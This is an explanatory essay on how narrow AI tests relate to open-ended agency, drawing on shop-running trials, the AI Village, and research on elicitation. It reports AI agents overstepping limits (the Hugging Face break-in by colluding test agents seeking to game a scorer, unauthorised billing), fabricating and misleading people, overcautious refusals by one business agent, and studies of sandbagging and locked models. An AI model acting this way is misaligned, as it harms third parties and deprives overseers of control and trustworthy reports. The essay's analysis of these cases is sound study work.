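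Comparing models released at about the same time would test predictive transfer more directly, because it would remove the agreement between tests that comes from newer models doing better at everything. If, among say a dozen models released in the same quarter, those with the highest checkable scores also did the best open-ended work, the scores would be useful for choosing an agent, even if all of the models fell well short of a competent employee.

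## What happens when AI agents are given open-ended responsibility?

Some researchers have tested open-ended agency directly by giving an agent a broad aim, such as running a profitable shop, along with money and the authority to spend it. These trials are expensive and hard to repeat, and most come from companies with an interest in the results. But they include difficulties that most benchmarks leave out, such as customers who bargain and employees who arrive late.

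### A year in a simulation

Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, started with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of the company's own account, says that the models of late 2024 struggled to carry out a series of actions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

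Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second version adds complications such as adversarial suppliers, and that each model's score is its average over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with a final balance of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, though the gap between the two Claude models is well within the margin of error. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best score.

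The simulation is long, but it has a clear score and a developer can restart it at any time. In those respects it is closer to a narrow task than to running a real business.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small fridge with some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

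The agent was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

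The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare, but Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes many other changes made around the same time. The agent got software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

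Adding a second agent as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the chief executive shared many of the other agent's weaknesses.

People still had to approve every purchase and step in when the agents made serious mistakes. The agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law has prohibited since 1958. The shopkeeper agent also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

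The shop's success also depended on its customers. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had their own machine, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and staff. An agent called Luna was given $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco store and told to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, took over a café in Stockholm with a $21,000 budget. In each business, a lead agent directs others that handle jobs such as purchasing, while people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

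Mona set up the café competently. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at running the café day to day. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and for canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days the agent ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, because the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process.

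Memory was also a problem in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded the agent of the attendance policy it had written. Better record-keeping in the harness might fix this. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs also suspects that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but may lack the strategic skill to turn a profit, and better record-keeping would help less with that.

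Neither business has made money so far. In November, the café usually had fewer than ten purchases a day, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

These losses are hard to interpret because rent and wages are high, and many shops run by people fail too. A fair comparison would need a human manager with a similar shop and the same budget. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco store except marketing for Andon Labs. The company also offers outsiders the platform that runs these businesses, so it benefits from attention whether its agents succeed or fail.

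### Businesses that agents invented

In other recent trials, agents had to decide what kind of business to run. Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models earned nothing and that almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately.

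*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), published on 5 December, reports the results of a more orderly version that Andon Labs ran. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
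|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away a customer it could have served in time. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill.

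Claude Fable 5.2 found things that people would pay for, such as energy reports for building permits and funeral programmes printed the same day, but it was less good at finding buyers cheaply. The page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that the funeral business lost $503 on two sales that brought in $338, so it must have spent about $840. Overall, 1.7% of clicks on the model's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the typical rate it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, a gap too large to put down to chance. But a three-day-old website has no reputation, which may explain some of the gap.

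The agents behaved much better than those in Bottleneck Labs' trial, although Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. The models were newer, but the rules were also stricter and banned unsolicited messages, which accounted for much of what went wrong in the earlier trial. Running the same models with and without the rules would show how much of the better behavior came from the models.

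### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, covers a wider range of goals. Between April and December 2025, it gave 19 models a total of 16 goals, including raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing poverty. Each agent had its own computer and internet access, and they all shared a group chat. They worked two to five hours a day and usually spent one to four weeks on a goal.

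With people advising them in the chat, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event for 23 people in a park. After the organisers closed the chat to outsiders, the agents sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. The experiment had no control group, so it could not have shown much. The organisers also had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethical approval.

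The agents typically failed by making things up or getting distracted. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that the list was real, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist.

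Models from late 2025 did much better than earlier ones. They fabricated less and stayed on task longer, though their effectiveness often dropped once they had done the most obvious things. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8, and in a project to build a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits while Sonnet made 8. Both models had the same environment and tools, so this comparison is better evidence that the models themselves improved than the two phases of Project Vend are. But these numbers measure speed rather than quality, and the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that had a chess program choose their moves.

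The AI Village team calls its results "existence proofs" because they show that something can happen, not how often it does. Each model had only one copy with one continuous memory, so an early mistake could affect months of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded its misclicks as software faults and came to expect more of them. The project has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

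### Agents that choose their own tasks

Even in the Village, people set the main goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, an agent set itself repetitive tasks, but this is an early result from a qualitative study of one agent, so it is weak evidence about today's best models.

The Village found a similar tendency when agents competed to play as many computer games as possible in a week. Agents that could see one another's progress copied successful choices and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the exercise without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. Choosing well requires leaving a tolerable option to look for a better one, which these agents rarely did by themselves.

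Later agents seem more inventive. In Andon Labs' December trial, Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses included a translation service and a Santa-themed one, as well as the permit reports and funeral programmes. But the task required separate businesses, and 77 hours is too short to tell whether an agent would abandon a bad idea for a better one.

### Better models or better support?

Old and new models faced much the same conditions in Vending-Bench and the Village, so the results suggest that newer models are better at open-ended work. In Project Vend, Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and customers over the same period. It reported no trial of the old model with the new tools, or of the new models with the old ones, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

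Since early 2025, agents have improved at open-ended work while METR's time horizons on bounded tasks have grown rapidly. They have gone from losing money on an office fridge to running vending machines at a profit, and have become less likely to lose track of their work or invent facts. Most of the improvement was in carrying out plans. Their progress has been less obvious in deciding what to sell, how much to spend on finding customers and when to give up.

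The trials also became harder. Agents that would now run the fridge well are instead given a shop with rent and wages, or asked to start a company from scratch. Continued losses therefore do not mean that agents have stopped improving. Repeating the 2025 office trial with a 2026 model and the original tools would be a simple way to measure progress.

### The Hugging Face incident

The business agents often did too little with broad authority. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with narrow assignments went far beyond them.

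OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit one particular weakness in a program, but an estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents, most of them with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

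Researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that the agents were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could get it to pass them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason.

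The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. Some assigned work to others, and they developed rules for claiming a job or vetoing a risky action. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But the coordination was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but more than 90% of those active on the message board while the attack was growing joined it. Only a handful of agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

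OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. They say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. More seriously, they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. They found errors in its work and expect that others remain. The number of agents and the attack itself are therefore more certain than the explanations of why agents joined.

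### Competence, overreach or persistence?

The incident is evidence of some open-ended competence. Nobody gave the agents a plan, yet they found intermediate goals, divided the work and adapted over several days. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even if it ran for a long time.

The agents' judgment was much weaker. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks as intended. They then spent days trying to get past a further check that they wrongly expected the scorer to make. The expectation was understandable, because they had been told in the instructions that other methods would fail, but hundreds of agents built an enormous project on it. Many joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. Breaking into computers also gives quick, clear feedback,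 because an attempt either gains access or doesn't, whereas a café manager who orders too much bread gets no such feedback about what customers will want next week.

Persistence in pursuing a narrow goal explains how the attack began. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and the agents' efforts centred on passing the test. The agents also became less interested in Hugging Face when the attack failed to produce what they wanted. Persistence does less to explain why agents helped others at the expense of their own scores. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as part of the job.

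Persistence alone also cannot explain why the agents ignored limits that they had recognised. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is a disposition to overreach, at least under those conditions, but it was not universal. One agent refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The 1,200 were also a small minority of all the agents in the test, although many of the others may never have found the message board.

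The most likely explanation combines all three. The agents were competent enough to pursue an assigned goal by means nobody gave them, too persistent to accept that the goal was impossible, and too willing to overstep limits when other agents did. They needed neither an ambition of their own nor the judgment to run a business to cause serious trouble. Repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment, first with only solvable tasks and then with impossible tasks but no contact between agents, could show how much of the behaviour depended on each condition.

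## Can delegating one task after another add up to general autonomy?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably achieved more as a group than any of them could have alone. General autonomy might arise similarly from many agents that each do a limited job, even if practice at one job doesn't make an agent better at others.

### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general machine intelligence is more likely to take the form of many specialized services than that of a single all-purpose agent. People want AI systems for the services they perform, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no service needs every skill. People will keep wanting new services, so a complete system must also include the service of developing new ones. Drexler calls such a system "comprehensive AI services" and thinks it could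 do anything a general agent could.

In Drexler's picture, every possible task is a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do. The system sends each request to a nearby tile. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service adapts an existing service or builds a new one, which takes longer. The ordinary services therefore never need far transfer, but the development service still does, because it has to handle the tasks that no existing service covers.

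Drexler's main evidence is that human organisations already work like this. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, and nobody there could do all the jobs. But each specialist also has a great deal of general ability. An accountant can notice that an order makes no sense and ask a chemist, while a very narrow service might just process it.

AI development has also taken a different course from the one the report seemed to describe, in which developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Today, a company's invoice agent and its negotiating agent may be the same model with different instructions and tools. A shared model gives every part of the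 system some general knowledge, but the parts may also share weaknesses.

### Who decides what the services do?

Drexler expects people to keep making the most important decisions. Companies and armies have strong reasons to let AI systems act directly where speed matters, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. But strategic decisions allow more time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from, so leaders would gain little by giving up their authority.

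The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects competition to push people out of such decisions. The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, not to Drexler. Karnofsky had proposed "tool AI", which would only give advice, much as Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can never make the process more than

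1 ÷ h

times faster. If half of a trading system's delay comes from waiting for a person, better software can at most double its speed.

This objection is weaker against Drexler, because his services can act and he reserves only strategy for people. If directors spend one day of a 90-day quarter on strategy, faster agents can speed up the company's work at most 90-fold. But the directors' share of the time grows as the agents get faster. Once agents can do the rest of the quarter's work in a day, strategy takes half the total time, and the company has a much stronger reason to replace the directors.

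Gwern also expects human checks to become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Chess players can see from their results when their judgement has stopped helping, but a company's directors may wait years to learn whether they were right to overrule an AI system, or never find out. Competition would therefore remove them more slowly.

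Someone also has to make sure the separate jobs serve the same purpose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could complete its task by accepting less accurate calculations or removing the measurement that revealed the problem, since either change would let the program finish, but it would ruin the science.

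Agents can already do some of this coordination. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent divides a question into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the answers. It can also order more searches, up to a limit, if it judges the results inadequate. But the user supplies the question, and the parts are mostly separate searches. Anthropic found that teams of agents were poorly suited to work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

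Running a company is that kind of work. When a customer pays late, the company has less cash, which affects how much it must borrow and what it can promise its suppliers. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent that acted as chief executive did little to improve the business. So far, adding agents has helped more with completing tasks than with deciding which tasks to do.

### The arithmetic of long chains

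Even very good services can combine into an unreliable system. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

At 98% success per step, an agent finishes a job of 20 steps 67% of the time and a job of 100 steps only 13% of the time. Checking the work helps a great deal. If a check catches a share c of the errors and the agent retries each caught step once, the chance of getting a step right rises to

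q = p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.98 and c = 0.9, q is about 0.998, and the agent finishes 100 steps about 79% of the time.

| Steps | No checks | Checks catch 90% of errors, one retry | Same checks, but half of retries fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 13% | 79% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 9% | Almost 0% |

The first two columns of results assume that errors are independent, so a failure at one step or attempt doesn't change the chance of failure at the next. In practice, an agent that has misunderstood a rule will probably misunderstand it again on the second attempt. The last column shows how much this affects the results. A checker that uses the same model may share the misunderstanding and miss the error.

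Long jobs can also succeed more often than the formula predicts when errors cluster in the same jobs. Suppose an agent gets every step right in 98 jobs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other two. Its average is still 98% per step, but it finishes 98% of its 100-step jobs instead of the 13% the formula gives.

Most organisations also survive many mistakes. A company can correct a receipt filed under the wrong heading, but it may not recover from sending all its cash to a fraudster. For an agent running a finance department, the total number of steps matters less than how many of them would do lasting damage if an error went uncaught.

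### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, then

chance of success = (½)^(t ÷ h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In the same way, an agent that succeeds at 98% of steps has a half-life of about 34 steps, which the checks and retries in the table would extend to about 293.

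A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the METR paper that introduced time horizons, reports that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

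Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = exp[−(t ÷ λ)^κ]

Here λ sets the length of task an agent can handle, and κ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

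People's success rate falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and they would have completed only 0.4% of those tasks. (Ord's 2025 paper mistakenly gives 6.25%.) Hamilton and Ord both suggest that people may be better at correcting their mistakes.

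The curves cannot establish that. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to 20% in the second, although the agent does not become more reliable as it works.

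Zhao also tested whether the length of a job affects its individual steps. In four experiments with two downloadable models, Zhao gave each model the same task at two lengths and compared its accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and the largest cause appeared to be the longer lists of information in the prompt. The chain formula is therefore too optimistic for a single agent on a long job, because p falls as n grows. This is a good reason to divide a long job among agents that each see only what they need.

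### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this division to its extreme. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

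The MAKER system assigns each move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. For each move, MAKER collects answers from several agents until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

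Suppose each agent is right with probability p, and all the agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is then

pᵏ ÷ [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes gives it a 99.9% chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake. For a 100-step task with 98% accuracy per step, the same method would raise the chance of finishing from 13% to 99.9%.

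This calculation also assumes independent errors, but MAKER's errors were not fully independent. A few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, although less often after MAKER discarded the suspicious answers.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy, and each move had one correct answer, so a program could check whether the agents' answers matched exactly. They distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one), and they tested MAKER only on execution. Voting would work much worse for a question such as whether a company should borrow money this month. If a model tends to be too cautious, more votes will make it more certain to choose the wrong answer.

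Meyerson and colleagues have also tried a version in which agents propose ways to divide a problem and then vote on them. Early results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but multiplication is well understood, so this is only a small step towards finding a strategy for open-ended work.

### Large teams of agents in 2026

In 2026, agents showed that they could find long solutions nobody had written out for them. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It proves that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time.

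People had chosen the problem and stated it precisely long before the agents began, and a computer checked the proof. The source of the main idea is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed part of the strategy as well as the goal.

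People had a larger role in another project. According to the company Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents that produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The agents had an existing human proof to follow, which runs to about 15,000 pages, but they did more than transcribe it, because they also exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

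Proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents. Each part has an exact statement, and a proof checker rejects any argument that does not prove it. An agent can therefore use results from thousands of others without knowing whether those agents are reliable. In terms of the chain formula, the checks catch almost every error, and agents can retry as often as the budget allows. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A company has no such checker for decisions like opening a new branch or dropping a supplier.

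The agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves without such direction, so agents can evidently do some of the integration. But OpenAI had set their goal, and their good coordination made their poor judgement more dangerous.

### Does delegated work make agents more capable?

A company that delegates work to agents also creates detailed records of how they did it, which developers can use for training. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developer can learn from millions of miles of driving every day and then improve all the cars. A human employee's experience, by contrast, mostly benefits that employee. Delegation could therefore build skill even without continual learning, because a later version of the model can learn from what all the earlier copies did.

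Gwern argues that systems that act will also learn faster than systems that only advise, because they can choose what to try. Some medical trials, for example, use early results to decide which treatments to test further, and can often reach a conclusion with far fewer patients than a trial with a fixed plan. An agent that settles disputes with suppliers could likewise try a new approach in uncertain cases and see what happens, while an adviser would learn only from the approaches people chose.

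These points are arguments rather than measurements. The records mostly cover work that people were already willing to delegate, and they are most useful when it soon becomes clear whether the work succeeded. A developer can usually find out within months whether an agent was right to approve an invoice, but not whether it was right to enter a new market. Learning from delegated work may therefore improve agents most at the kinds of task they already do. Records of people correcting agents could help with harder judgements if they include the reasons for the corrections.

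Agents can also accomplish more because companies change the work around them. Schneier and Sanders recommend giving agents fast, repeatable tasks that they can do separately, with clear written instructions for each handoff. People would keep the jobs that need context and judgement. Better tools and procedures similarly helped the agents in Anthropic's shop.

These changes can let the whole system do more without making the agents more skilled. If a company divides an open-ended job into ten well-defined tasks, it has done some of the open-ended work itself. An agent's success at those tasks doesn't show that it could have divided the job equally well.

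### More permission or more skill?

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that the agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

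Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently still supervised it, but instead of approving every action in advance, they let it work and stepped in when something looked wrong.

The longest stretches grew steadily rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already work more independently than people let them. Much of the growth may therefore have come from people giving the models more freedom, though users may also have chosen larger tasks or learned to write better instructions. Experience may not be the only reason experienced users give the agent more freedom than new users do, because people who trust it may be more likely to keep using it. The comparison between chess players and everyone else has the same weakness.

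An agent can also do most of the work without working independently. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a report by the news site Decrypt, covers findings that Google DeepMind published in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. AI was therefore much less autonomous than the amount of code it wrote would suggest.

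The 88% figure also depends on both what the agent was allowed to do and what it was able to do. Some changes may have needed a person because the agent would have got them wrong, others because nobody had told it what the software was for, and others because company rules required it. To separate these causes, a company could have the same agent complete a random sample of changes twice in a safe copy of the software, once with a person's help and once alone. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which was which. If the two sets were equally good, the company could let the agent do more without improving the model. If the unaided work was worse, the agent would need more skill or better information before it made sense to give it wider permission.

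## How can testers find general autonomy that narrow tests miss?

Testers can overestimate an agent that succeeds at narrow tasks, for example by concluding that an agent that matches invoices perfectly could also run accounts payable. They can also underestimate an agent that fails at accounts payable only because it has nowhere to keep notes, which a developer could fix in an afternoon with a better harness. Testers call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation". The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

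### How much a result should count

Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an agent could run accounts payable. After a test result, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the agent is capable = a ÷ (a + b)

where a is how often capable agents get that result and b is how often incapable agents get it. The percentages for a and b below are invented.

| Result | Capable agents (a) | Incapable agents (b) | Chance that the agent is capable |
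|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at matching invoices, as most agents do | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Passes at matching invoices, as few incapable agents do | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Fails at accounts payable after little elicitation | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Fails at accounts payable after thorough elicitation | 10% | 95% | 10% |

How much weight testers should give each result depends on how skills transfer. If one general ability governs most tasks, success on narrow tasks is good evidence of broader ability, and a failure at broader work is more likely to have a minor cause that better elicitation would remove. Testers should then worry more about underestimating the agent. If developers have to build each skill separately, success on narrow tasks is weak evidence, and overestimating the agent is the bigger danger. A failure at broader work is then more likely to mean that the agent lacks a skill, though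 this may not last, because the developer can train that skill next.

If a group of agents gains autonomy by delegating to one another, testing one agent at a time can miss it, so testers have to examine the whole group.

### Prompts, tools, attempts and training

The simplest kind of elicitation is a better prompt. A tester can explain the aim, describe good work and tell the agent to check its results. If performance jumps, the agent had the skill but was not using it, like the people who remembered the story of the general but needed a hint to apply it to the tumour. In open-ended work, however, noticing what matters is part of the job. Telling an invoice agent to compare its written procedure with company policy tests whether it can compare two documents, but not whether it would think to do so, so the tester needs scores both with and without the hint.

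The next step is to improve the tools and harness. An agent that forgets old orders may manage a café much better with a searchable record of them. If it still orders too much bread, poor memory was not the only problem. General supports such as notes, calculators and calendars are fair additions. It is not fair for the harness to make the agent review its cash every Monday and seek a loan when the balance falls below $50,000, because the tester has made some of the financial decisions.

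Testers can also give the agent more attempts, which makes at least one good result more likely. In open-ended work, this helps only if the agent can recognise its best attempt. It also has to make those attempts before it acts, because it can't send several payments and then choose one.

The most powerful method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a limited set of examples. If a model that failed a task succeeds after training on 50 examples from other companies, it probably had most of the skill already. If it needs 50,000, it probably learned something new from the training, although researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Fine-tuning is hardest to use for open-ended work because there are few good examples to imitate and no quick score to reward. If the examples resemble the test too closely, the result measures near transfer.

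### Models with locked skills

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, testers can't tell whether the method was poor or the model lacked the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of fine-tuning as an elicitation method. They used models whose hidden skills they already knew, having trained each one to do its best only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

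A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a skill fully. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including skills locked with a different password. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, though less reliably. The model already had the other skills before they were unlocked, so it may just have learned to stop imitating a weak model, even though the unlocking looks like far transfer.

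Later experiments tested models whose abilities were harder to uncover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used a more robust lock to hide a skill. Better prompts still recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it in programming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

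These results are more encouraging for skills that a person can demonstrate than for open-ended agency, because nobody can write a short, correct demonstration of how to manage a company's money for five years.

Testers can also look for signs that a model is holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning before the model was released. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning is reliable only if that reasoning is honest and complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

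### From software tasks to the pace of research

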